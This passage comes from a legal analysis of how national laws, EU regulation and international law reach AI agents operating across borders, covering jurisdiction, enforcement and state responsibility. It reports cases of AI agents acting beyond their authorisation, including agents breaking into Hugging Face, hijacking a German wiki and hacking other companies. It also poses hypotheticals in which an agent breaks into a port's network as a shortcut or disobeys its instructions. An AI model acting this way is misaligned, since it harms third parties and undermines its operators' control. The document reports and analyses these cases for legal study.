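- how far mandatory consumer protection should limit the parties' choice of law.

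Svantesson is less convinced that AI creates new problems, and describes most of them as new versions of internet disputes that courts have failed to settle for years. The German buyer example largely supports him, because the contract and tort rules mostly gave an answer regardless of how the agent worked. The HCCH's questions become more pressing when nobody can identify the operator, because courts then can't apply rules based on the operator's residence.

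The HCCH's members met from 3 to 6 March 2026 and did not start work on a treaty about AI. HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026) instructs the staff to keep monitoring developments, subject to available resources, and to report in 2027. If the report proposes going beyond monitoring, the members will consider UNCITRAL's work when deciding whether to do so. They also postponed until 2027 a decision on whether to advance a draft convention on parallel lawsuits in different countries. The convention could help if the German manufacturer and the Singapore firm each sued at home.

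In the meantime, the European Law Institute is working with UNCITRAL on standard terms for businesses that use automated contracting. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft, published in May, that the institute has not yet approved.

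## How far do national AI laws reach beyond their borders?

National AI laws often apply to companies that have no office in the country. The EU AI Act, for example, can impose duties on a foreign company merely because somebody in the EU uses its AI agent's output. Governments find it much harder to enforce such laws abroad. Since 2022, European data protection authorities have imposed more than €95 million in penalties on one American company, and they are not known to have collected any of it.

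In a private lawsuit, a court chooses one country's law for each claim. A regulator applies only its own country's law, so an operator active in several countries may have to obey all of their laws at once.

### Five ways to regulate an agent run from abroad

| Method | When the law applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the market | The company supplies its product in the country | EU AI Act, Article 2(1)(a) |
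| Output used in the territory | Somebody there uses what the system produces | EU AI Act, Article 2(1)(c) |
| Targeting residents | The company offers people there a service or monitors them | GDPR, Article 3(2) |
| Nationality | The company belongs to the state | US orders for data that American companies store abroad |
| Conditions of market access | The company wants to sell there | China's rules on generative AI services for the public |

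The first method is close to ordinary territorial jurisdiction, because the sale happens in the country. The second and third rely more on effects there.

Conditions on market access are the easiest to enforce because the state can keep the product out. China's rules let the authorities block foreign AI services that don't comply. Such conditions can also change what companies do elsewhere. California, which gets nearly all its pork from other states, bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens. The US Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023 and rejected the argument that a state may never pass a law that in practice controls business outside its borders.

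### Whom the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An agent's deployer is normally its operator. If a company builds an agent on somebody else's model, the Act treats the company as the provider of the agent and the model's developer as the provider of the model.

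The EU AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based, and to deployers located in the EU (Article 2(1), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws). Point (c) of the article extends the Act to providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

Point (c) prevents a simple form of evasion. Without it, a German bank could have a contractor outside the EU run loan applications through an AI system and send back only the scores. The system would never be on the EU market.

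The Act's introductory recitals describe the same rule more narrowly, as covering output "intended to be used" in the EU, and *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) considers the difference material. Suppose a Brazilian firm's agent writes a market report for a Brazilian client, and the client forwards it to its Paris office. The firm never intended anyone in the EU to use the report, so the recital would exclude the firm. The article's wording covers the firm anyway, though the firm may never find out. Recitals help courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so the firm cannot safely rely on the narrower version.

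It is also unclear what counts as using an agent's output under the AI Act. If an agent in Texas sends a sales offer to a company in Lyon, the company uses the output when it reads the offer. If the agent rejects an applicant in Lyon for a job in Texas, the employer uses the decision in Texas, even though the applicant is in France. If an agent breaks into a computer in Lyon, it is odd to say anyone there uses its output. The AI Act therefore fits an agent's services better than its intrusions, which fall more naturally under criminal law.

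#### The duty to appoint a representative

Article 22 of the EU AI Act requires foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they make a high-risk system available on the EU market. Article 54 places the same duty on foreign providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for many open-source models. Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* describes the duty more broadly, saying that foreign suppliers must appoint a representative.

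The representative keeps the provider's documents available to the authorities and answers their questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the authorities why. A regulator can fine the representative for its own failures, but the Act does not make it pay the provider's fines.

The EU AI Act does not require foreign deployers to appoint a representative in the EU. On the wording of Article 22, it also does not require this of providers that are covered only because their systems' output reaches the EU. Regulators therefore often have nobody in the EU to contact when they apply the output rule, which has the widest reach.

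#### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves Article 2(1) and the duty to appoint a representative unchanged but postpones the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

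| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules in force |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending |
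| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published only one standard. The transparency duties in Article 50 were not postponed. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that they have applied since August, so a provider whose agent talks to people in the EU must already make sure they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious.

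The amendments also divide supervision between the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. If the same company provides both the model and the agent, generally only the AI Office can enforce the Act against it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and finance. If a company builds its agent on another developer's model, national authorities normally supervise the agent. The AI Office may carry out remote and on-site inspections, but to inspect a server in California it would need the company's cooperation or American consent.

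### How the GDPR differs

Under Article 3(1), the GDPR applies to personal data that a company handles "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU, even if the servers are elsewhere. The connection between the data handling and the establishment can be fairly loose. In 2014 the European Court of Justice applied similar wording in an earlier directive to Google's search engine, which the American parent ran, because a Spanish subsidiary sold advertising on it.

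Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers companies with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A website does not count as offering goods or services to people in the EU just because they can open it. Regulators look for signs that the company intended to serve them, such as prices in euros or delivery to EU countries. Article 3(3) may cover some satellites but rarely matters on land.

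The test of intention protects the Brazilian firm in the earlier example better than the AI Act does, but it works less well if an agent chooses whom to contact. Suppose a Brazilian company tells its agent to find buyers for used machinery, without naming any countries, and the agent writes to several self-employed builders in Portugal. The company could say it never intended to trade there. A regulator would answer that the company set no limits and willingly took the orders. The regulator has the better argument, at least after the first Portuguese sale, because the company can see where its customers are and tell the agent to stop.

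Most companies covered by Article 3(2) of the GDPR must appoint a representative in the EU, whether they decide how to use the data or process it for somebody else. In 2021 the Dutch regulator announced a €525,000 fine against Locatefamily.com, a website that publishes people's addresses, for not having an EU representative.

### The reach of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It defines these models by the computing power used to train them, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The definitions do not mention where the developer is or where it trained the model, so a developer in Beijing or Paris could meet them. But California's courts presume that a state statute does not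 govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to. To apply SB 53 to a foreign developer, they would probably require a connection to California, such as customers there.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As the legislature passed it in 2025, it covers only frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Almost any popular frontier model would meet this condition, because a model operates partly in New York if an agent built on it answers customers there.

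Both laws mostly regulate developers. A small company that builds a dangerous agent on someone else's model normally has no duties under either law, wherever it is based. General laws on fraud, hacking and consumer protection would still apply to it.

### An agent that acts in 30 countries

Suppose a Canadian company sells an AI agent that finds, interviews and ranks job candidates. Employers use it in 30 countries, including ten EU members, South Korea, China and the United States. The agent runs on a model from a large California developer.

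The European Commission's examples of high-risk AI include systems that assess whether someone can get a certain job, so from December 2027 the Canadian company will need risk management, logs, human oversight and an EU representative. The same regulation applies in all ten EU countries, so they count as one jurisdiction for most of these requirements. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and it also requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in the country.

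| Duty | How it combines with other countries' rules |
|---|---|
| Tell candidates that they are dealing with an AI | Stacks: one clear notice satisfies most countries |
| Test the agent, keep logs and let humans intervene | Stacks: the company can build to the strictest standard |
| Appoint local representatives | Stacks: each market may need its own |
| Report serious incidents with the underlying model | Stacks: the developer has 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California |
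| Hand over records to a foreign authority | Can conflict: European and Chinese law restrict it |

Rules that add to one another can still be expensive to follow, but the company can obey all of them. Some rules that appear to conflict can also be obeyed together. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare results by sex, race and ethnicity. EU law restricts the use of ethnic data, though the amended AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use it to detect bias when strictly necessary. They may not pass this data to other parties, which would seem to rule out an outside auditor. The company can avoid the problem by using only data about New York candidates for the New York audit.

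Demands for records cause harder conflicts. If an American agency investigating discrimination ordered the company to produce interview logs from Germany and China, the order alone would not justify sending the German data under Article 48 of the GDPR. Chinese law forbids giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. But a foreign prohibition does not automatically excuse a company from complying with an American order. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a French blocking statute did not prevent American courts from ordering French companies to produce evidence. The company could reduce the risk by storing each country's logs separately and asking the agency to use a treaty procedure, though that procedure might take months.

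The agent may also make the company subject to the law of a thirty-first country. If it finds a promising engineer in Kenya and starts an interview, Kenyan data protection law may apply before anyone in Canada notices. The company needs to limit both where it sells the product and where the agent may contact people.

### Why a data centre's nationality can matter more than its location

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled in its favour because the emails were stored abroad. Congress changed the law in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it.

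The study of 775 data centre projects outside the United States gives a rough idea of how much computing this kind of jurisdiction could cover. Richardson and colleagues searched public information up to the third quarter of 2024 for projects in 193 countries and found them in 123. They found sources with an AI search tool and checked the entries by hand. They counted a company as a data centre's operator if it ran the facility or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

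The projects represented $360 billion of existing and planned investment. The researchers could confirm domestic companies as operators for only 11% of it and American companies for 48%. Recorded investment involved American but not Chinese operators in 26 countries, and Chinese but not American operators in eight.

The researchers combined their result with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, the US government may have a claim over about 76% of the total:

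0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The calculation counts every project with an unknown operator as non-American, and these projects make up 36% of the investment. If they had the same mix of operators as the known projects, the American share would be about 75% rather than 48%, and the worldwide figure would rise to roughly 89%. But Chinese projects are probably missing from the public record, and counting them would lower the figure.

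Researchers have suggested that data centre companies could keep records of AI computing, verify developers' commitments and enforce rules for governments. An American order to disconnect a customer in France would probably work if Microsoft or Amazon could carry it out from the United States. But France could order the same company to keep the customer connected, and France would have authority over the company's data centre and staff there. The company would then have to decide which order to obey, based on which government could do it more harm.

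### The Clearview AI fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for searching the photographs. It said the GDPR did not apply to it because it had no office or customers in the EU. European regulators replied that the GDPR did apply because Clearview was monitoring people in their countries.

| Authority | Penalties |
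|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) |
| France | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million for ignoring the order (2023) |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) |

By October 2025, none of the authorities that had fined Clearview was known to have collected anything. Clearview had no European bank accounts to seize, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. For example, the California statute that helps private claimants enforce foreign money judgments excludes fines and penalties. A German manufacturer may therefore have a better chance of enforcing a damages judgment in an American court than the French government has of enforcing a fine.

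Britain's case against Clearview shows that a regulator can establish that its law applies to a foreign company without collecting any money. The Information Commissioner fined Clearview about £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because the company served only foreign law enforcement and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal held that British data protection law did apply and sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal.

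Regulators and privacy campaigners have looked for other ways to put pressure on Clearview. The Dutch data protection authority said it was considering whether the company's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. If this leads to a criminal case, the managers could be arrested if they travel to Europe.

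A company that wants European customers has more to lose. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, although OpenAI then had no office in the EU. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy without the authority having to seize anything, and restored it about four weeks later after making changes the authority had asked for. The operator of an agent that scrapes European websites for clients elsewhere would be in Clearview's position, because it would lose nothing by being shut out of the European market.

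### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court after the company's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. The state wants an injunction, repayment of profits and $2,500 for each violation. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the state accuses the company of knowingly testing the technology without adequate safeguards.

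OpenAI's main office is in San Francisco, so California can regulate the testing, and the state's courts have power over the company wherever the agents went. Neither legal ground depends on a special rule for AI or for conduct abroad. Reports of the filing mention no dispute over jurisdiction.

Governments with weaker connections to OpenAI may also have claims. Stanciuc reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's agents also affected a German website and took data from Australian government sites. Germany and Australia could base claims on those effects in their territory, but they would have more trouble compelling the company to produce internal records. Within the United States, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes 15 states pressing the company for answers about the same incident.

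Florida's Attorney General has sued companies incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco under Florida's consumer law. The suit has led to a dispute over which court should hear the case, and OpenAI is trying to keep it away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

### Should AI laws reach this far?

The main argument for broad reach is that an operator can move an agent to another country's servers in minutes, while the people it affects stay where they are. If only the law of the server's location applied, companies could choose the most permissive country even when the harm occurred in others. Local competitors would also face stricter rules than foreign companies selling the same service.

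Critics of laws that reach abroad appeal to comity, the respect that states and courts show for other countries' laws and interests. A country that regulates every output reaching its residents may in effect decide what people elsewhere can build or read. The European Court of Justice considered this concern in a 2019 case in which France's data protection authority wanted Google to remove certain search results worldwide. The court noted that many countries balance privacy and access to information differently, and held that EU law did not require worldwide removal, though it did not forbid national authorities from ordering it in a suitable case.

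A similar compromise for agents would be to regulate what an agent does to people in the country but not what it does elsewhere. This is practical if the operator can give the agent different settings for each country. It is less practical for rules on how developers train models, since one model usually serves every market. Those rules tend to affect people in other countries even if the legislature did not intend it.

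Courts have good reason to excuse a company that cannot obey two conflicting laws, but such conflicts do not justify exempting foreign companies altogether. In most of the conflicts in the 30-country example, the company could obey every law by spending more money or leaving a market. Small firms will find that harder than large ones, and some will stay out of countries whose residents would have liked their product.

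Selective enforcement is a more serious objection. When a law covers thousands of foreign companies, regulators have wide discretion over whom to pursue, and they will naturally choose those with local assets or well-known names. A company that opens an office and appoints a representative is then easier to fine than one that ignores the law. OpenAI has made a related complaint at home. Its spokesman said that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that he said every major lab has found.

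Regulators can't pursue everyone, but they could choose more fairly by publishing their priorities and concentrating on foreign operators that knew, or could easily have found out, that their agents were affecting people in the country. The EU could go further and put the recital's test of intention into Article 2(1)(c) itself. The Act would then no longer cover the Brazilian firm whose client forwarded a report to Paris, but it would still cover the contractor scoring loan applications for a German bank.

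## When must a state answer for an AI agent run by a private company?

A state does not normally answer for what a private company's AI agent does abroad. It does answer if the company was acting for the state, or if the state failed to take reasonable care to prevent the harm. Outer space is an exception, because states bear responsibility for private activities there as well as their own.

A state responsible for a breach must stop it and repair the harm. This duty could help a victim who can't collect from the operator, since the claim is between governments and does not depend on where the operator keeps its money. But the victim's own government has to bring the claim, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear it only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction. Otherwise, according to Just Security, the injured state can take countermeasures such as sanctions, or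 turn to the UN Security Council, which political divisions often prevent from acting.

### When private conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, finished its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* in 2001. International courts widely treat the articles' main rules as customary international law, although the articles are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations.

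Suppose a Canadian security company tells its AI agent to scan a Chilean port's network for weaknesses from outside the network. The agent breaks in because that lets it finish the scan faster, and the port's cranes stop for two days. Whether the break-in counts as Canada's act depends on how the company is connected to the Canadian government.

Article 4 attributes to a state whatever its organs do in their official capacity. Organs include ministries, armed forces, courts and local governments. If the Canadian navy had run the agent itself, the break-in would be Canada's act. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) treats this as settled, no matter what carried out the individual action. Under Article 7, an organ's conduct remains the state's even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, so Canada could not avoid attribution by showing that the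 navy had told the agent to stay outside. A private company is not an organ unless it depends so completely on the government that it is merely the government's instrument.

The Commission's commentary says that a state cannot act by itself, so there must be "some action or omission by a human being or group". Some scholars conclude that an AI agent cannot act for a state under present law. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article about designing agents to obey treaties, replies that some human action is enough, and that people nearly always deploy, configure and instruct an agent. This reply is convincing, because a navy could not deny responsibility for a missile on the grounds that a computer had guided it.

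Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that runs a prison. If a Canadian statute had given the company police powers over computer networks, and the company was using those powers, the break-in would be Canada's act. Article 7 applies here too, so this would be true even though the agent disobeyed. An ordinary contract to test networks does not give a company governmental authority.

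Article 8 would matter most if Canada's intelligence service had hired the company. It attributes private conduct to a state if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák argues that these are three separate tests, and the Commission's commentary confirms that any one of them is enough.

According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally bear the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Canada's responsibility would depend on whether the break-in was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Breaking in to finish the scan is arguably incidental, while using the port's computers to mine cryptocurrency clearly goes beyond the mission. When agents break rules, they often do so as a shortcut to their assigned task, so many of their violations could count as incidental.

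If the intelligence service had controlled the operation, Canada would be responsible even if the agent ignored particular instructions. But control is hard to prove. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the ICJ found that the United States had financed, organised, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped them select targets. It still did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because Nicaragua had not shown that American officials had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control", but in 2007 the ICJ declined to adopt it for state responsibility.

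*Treaty-Following AI* argues that a government has effective control of the agents it deploys because it supplies their computing power and can stop them at any moment. With a private agent, the company usually has this control. Any legal power Canada has to order the company to switch the agent off would not amount to control under Article 8, because otherwise states would be responsible for every business they regulate. Lending the company government processors would not be enough either, just as equipping the contras was not. Even a state-owned company is in principle separate from the state, unless the government uses its ownership to bring about the particular result.

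Canada could also become responsible for the break-in afterwards if it "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own under Article 11. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the ICJ held Iran responsible for the occupation from that point. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that publicly approving an agent's conduct, or continuing to supply it with computing power, might imply adoption. The Commission's commentary is stricter and treats verbal approval as insufficient, so a minister's praise for the agent's skill would not by itself make Canada responsible.

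### The exception for outer space

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private entities carry them out. Allowing companies into space but making states responsible for them was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep companies out, and the United States, which wanted to let them in. On the traditional reading, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds*, the treaty treats every private American space venture much like a government one.

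*Outer Space Liability for Damages* says the prevailing reading is that private national activities are automatically attributable to the state. The same work reports that Pedrazzi disagrees, arguing that a state answers only for failing to authorise and supervise those activities, and can avoid responsibility by proving that it did both and that the activity was beyond its control. *Responsibility in Space Law*, by Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar, includes both approaches. Mosteshar attributes private acts to the state, while Hobe describes a duty to authorise and supervise them.

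Curtis Schmeichel, a Canadian diplomat, argued in a 2010 book that Article VI merely restates the general rules on attribution. This reading has some support, since the treaty elsewhere uses "national" for acts of states and "nationals" for private persons, and a treaty of broad principles is an unlikely place to change those rules so much. Bin Cheng, who did most to establish the prevailing reading, relied on the word "and" in Article VI, which makes states responsible for national activities "and for assuring" that those activities conform to the treaty. If states had to answer only for poor supervision, the first half of that sentence would add nothing. Cheng's argument fits the text and the compromise better, and many national space laws are consistent with it.

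The disagreement matters most when an agent disobeys everyone. Suppose an agent on an American company's satellite blocks an Indian satellite's signals against its operator's instructions. On the prevailing reading, the United States answers for this however careful its regulators were. On Pedrazzi's, it can defend itself by proving proper supervision. On Schmeichel's, India would have to show something like government instructions or control. India would in any case have to identify a broken obligation, such as the treaty's duty of due regard for other states' interests. (Compensation under the Liability Convention is separate and does not require a breach.)

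### Does Article VI cover everything an agent does from orbit?

On a narrow reading, Article VI covers only the operation of the spacecraft. Steering, transmitting and releasing debris are activities in outer space, but a customer's agent that negotiates contracts or attacks a port is acting on Earth through a computer in orbit. The National Law Review supports this view of the treaties' purpose, describing them as built for physical harms and state actors. The narrow reading also avoids the odd result that the attack on the Chilean port would become Canada's act merely because the Canadian company had moved its agent from a data centre in Toronto to one in orbit.

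On the broad reading, the computing is an activity in outer space, and the text has no exception for software. Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth*, discussing orbital data centres, treats activities in outer space generally as national activities for which a state is responsible. Earlier UN practice also supports this reading. The 1986 remote sensing principles repeat the rule of responsibility and define remote sensing to include processing and distributing the data. In 1982 the General Assembly applied similar language to satellite television, where the harm governments feared came from the programmes. The 1982 principles carry less weight because the United States and other Western governments voted against them.

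The International Bar Association's *In orbit* advises operators to determine whether their hardware, software and ground systems form a space object, hybrid infrastructure or a supporting service. The narrow reading becomes stronger the more a system resembles a service run from the ground. On either reading, Article VI covers an agent that sends commands to another satellite.

The broad reading would treat the agent's conduct as the state's own, but the victim's government would still have to show that the conduct would be unlawful if the state had done it. Shutting down a foreign port would probably meet that test, but overcharging a foreign customer normally would not, so a government would not have to answer for every fraud. The broad reading therefore matters mainly for serious attacks, and a government that licenses orbital data centres would be prudent to assume that it may have to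 answer for such attacks.

### The duty to take reasonable care

A state must also take reasonable steps to prevent activities under its control, including private ones, from harming others. This duty is called due diligence. If the state fails to meet it, it answers for its own omission, so the victim's government does not have to attribute the company's act to the state.

In *Trail Smelter*, fumes from a private Canadian smelter damaged farms and forests in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The tribunal held Canada responsible on the basis of the damage alone, without asking how careful the government had been. It had already awarded $78,000, and it now limited the smelter's emissions and required monitoring.

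In *Corfu Channel* (1949), Albania's responsibility depended on whether it knew about mines in its waters. Two British warships struck the mines, and more than forty sailors died. The ICJ held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about them. Albania's breach was failing to warn the ships. The court allowed Britain to prove Albania's knowledge by inference because Albania had exclusive control of the area.

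*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned privately owned mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The ICJ held that, to prevent pollution, a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators. It must also assess the environmental impact beforehand if a project may seriously harm a neighbour. Uruguay breached its treaty duties by authorising the mills before properly informing the river commission and Argentina. Argentina did not prove illegal pollution, and the completed mill stayed open.

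In a 2015 advisory opinion requested by seven West African states, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a flag State must take all necessary measures to stop its ships from fishing illegally in other states' exclusive economic zones. The State breaches this duty if it fails to take such measures, which include adopting adequate penalties and investigating reports of violations, but a ship's violation alone does not put the State in breach. The same distinction should apply when flag States supervise ships steered by software.

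In its climate opinion of July 2025, the ICJ said states have a stringent duty of due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, and the court mentioned licences and subsidies for fossil fuels as possible breaches. What a state must do depends on the available science, the risk, international standards and its capabilities. Since this was an advisory opinion, the court did not find any particular state in breach.

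### What would reasonable care require for agents?

No court has applied these duties to AI agents. The table shows what a government might reasonably do, reasoning from the cases.

| Measure | Closest support | Application to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Control over operators in *Pulp Mills* | Prior approval for agents that could do serious damage abroad |
| Testing | Prior assessment in *Pulp Mills* | Checks on whether an agent stays within its instructions, repeated after major updates |
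| Incident reporting | The duty to warn in *Corfu Channel* | Prompt reports of break-ins, which the government passes to the country affected |
| A means to stop agents | Action against violators in the fisheries opinion | Power to make an operator or data centre disconnect an agent at any hour |

What a state must do to exercise due diligence depends on the risk, so it would not have to license every shopping assistant. But passing a strict statute would not be enough if the state never checked whether companies obeyed it.

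Partnership on AI staff, writing in Just Security, recommend similar steps: tests before and after release, ways to detect failures, limits on what agents can do, human oversight of high-stakes decisions and remedies for victims. They say international law "arguably" imposes a duty of due diligence on states that let companies develop or deploy agents in their territory. In their view, the duty protects companies and individuals abroad as well as other states, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it.

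American incident reporting falls well short of this. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the AI transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to disclose only "critical safety incidents", which involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki in May 2026 until outside researchers uncovered it, and it was probably not legally required to. A government cannot warn the affected country about such incidents if it does not hear of them.

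The United States could not blame the gap on its states, because the commentary on Article 4 attributes the conduct of regional governments to the country as a whole, even if the central government cannot overrule them.

Several countries can owe the duty at once. If the Canadian company ran its agent on servers in Ireland, Canada could regulate the company, while Ireland could order the data centre to disconnect the agent. Ireland might have no reason to know about the agent until Chile complained, but after that it would find it hard to defend doing nothing.

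### Is the duty binding in cyberspace?

Governments disagree about whether due diligence is binding law online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" the use of their territory for wrongful acts through information technology, but presented this as a voluntary norm. The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have questioned whether a binding rule exists for cyberspace. The Netherlands and Japan say one exists, and the African Union took the same view in a common position adopted in 2024.

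The dispute is partly about how customary international law develops. Supporters think *Corfu Channel* states a general rule for any use of territory, so nobody needs to prove a separate rule for computers. Sceptics want evidence that states follow the rule online because they consider it law, and they can point out that governments chose the word "should". Due diligence requires reasonable steps and does not require a state to know everything that happens on its networks, so some sceptics' fear of a duty to monitor all internet traffic is exaggerated.

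Another objection is that the duty of due diligence may cover only physical harm. *Treaty-Following AI* explains that the International Law Commission's separate articles on preventing transboundary harm deal with harm through "physical consequences", which might include stopped cranes but probably not stolen files. The paper quotes Talita Dias, who answers that most states that have addressed the question apply due diligence to harm online as well as offline. This is good evidence of where the law is heading, but a state that has consistently rejected the duty would still contest a claim.

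### Does unforeseeable behaviour excuse a state?

Just Security identifies an accountability gap, because state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm and agents may act unpredictably. Whether the gap exists depends on the basis of the claim. If Canada's navy runs the agent, attribution does not depend on what anyone foresaw. *Treaty-Following AI* cites Pacholska's description of the rules as an "objective regime", in which intention is in principle irrelevant. Knowledge or intention matters only where the specific obligation requires it. Canada could plead force majeure under Article 23 only if an unforeseen event beyond its control had made it materially impossible to comply. The plea fails if Canada caused the situation or accepted the risk, as it arguably would by deploying an unpredictable agent.

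Foreseeability matters much more for due diligence, since a state can hardly take precautions against a danger that nobody could have recognised. But foreseeing the type of harm should be enough. If a regulator knows that such agents sometimes enter networks without permission, it does not have to predict which port an agent will attack or how the agent will get in.

By late 2026, a government with major AI developers in its territory would find it difficult to deny knowing this. Newsroom America lists OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, four incidents involving Anthropic's Claude, and Google's acknowledgement that Gemini had hacked other companies. The standard of reasonable care can also become stricter as knowledge improves.

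In the case of the German wiki, the American government could have said in May, with some justification, that it did not know what OpenAI's agents were doing. That defence would have been weaker if the government did not know because American law did not make companies report it, since *Pulp Mills* requires states to be vigilant. Germany's claim would still be difficult, because hijacking one website may not be serious enough to trigger the duty. Germany would have a much better case if an identical attack hit a German hospital in December, provided it could also show that American precautions had been inadequate.

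### Making states answer by treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design their agents to refuse any action that would violate a chosen treaty. It argues that this could work even if nobody had settled who is responsible for violations, because other governments could still retaliate or leave the treaty. But it argues for attributing the agents' acts to the state that deploys them, partly so that an agent skilled in legal reasoning cannot argue that the treaty does not bind it. It suggests using the existing Articles on State Responsibility, because a special liability regime would take too long to negotiate.

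The article mostly leaves private agents aside, but it suggests several ways to include them. A treaty could oblige each government to require by law that private agents be treaty-following, or to deploy its own agents to police them. It could also make each government answer for violations by any agent operating from its territory.

The last option would remove most arguments about control and foreseeability, much as Article VI does in space. It would also give governments a strong reason to supervise companies closely. Countries with many developers or data centres would have the least reason to sign, because they would take on the most risk. A treaty could make the rule more acceptable by limiting it to a few serious acts, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals, and leaving the rest to due diligence.

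## What can be done when no operator can be found?

If nobody can find an AI agent's operator, a court can still act against the agent's money and the companies that keep it running. Maritime law has long had a similar procedure for ships whose owners don't appear in court, but private claimants have no general equivalent for software.

Suppose an agent sells trading software online and pays for its own computing from a cryptocurrency wallet. It breaks into a Danish shop's computers and causes $400,000 of damage. The wallet holds $150,000 in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that a company issues and keeps at a fixed value, and $250,000 in ether, which no company controls. Whoever launched the agent rented a German server under a false name.

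The shop should first find out why there seems to be no operator. If the operator has died, the shop can sue the estate. If the creator is alive but can no longer control the agent, a court might still hold the creator liable. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) suggests strict liability for the "Parent" of an "Orphan AI", even if careful programming could not have prevented the harm. The rest of this example assumes that the shop finds nobody.

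### Do such agents exist?

Software already carries out financial transactions with no human involved, as Wu (2026) notes in *Where AI meets blockchain*. Surviving without an operator is much harder. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence:

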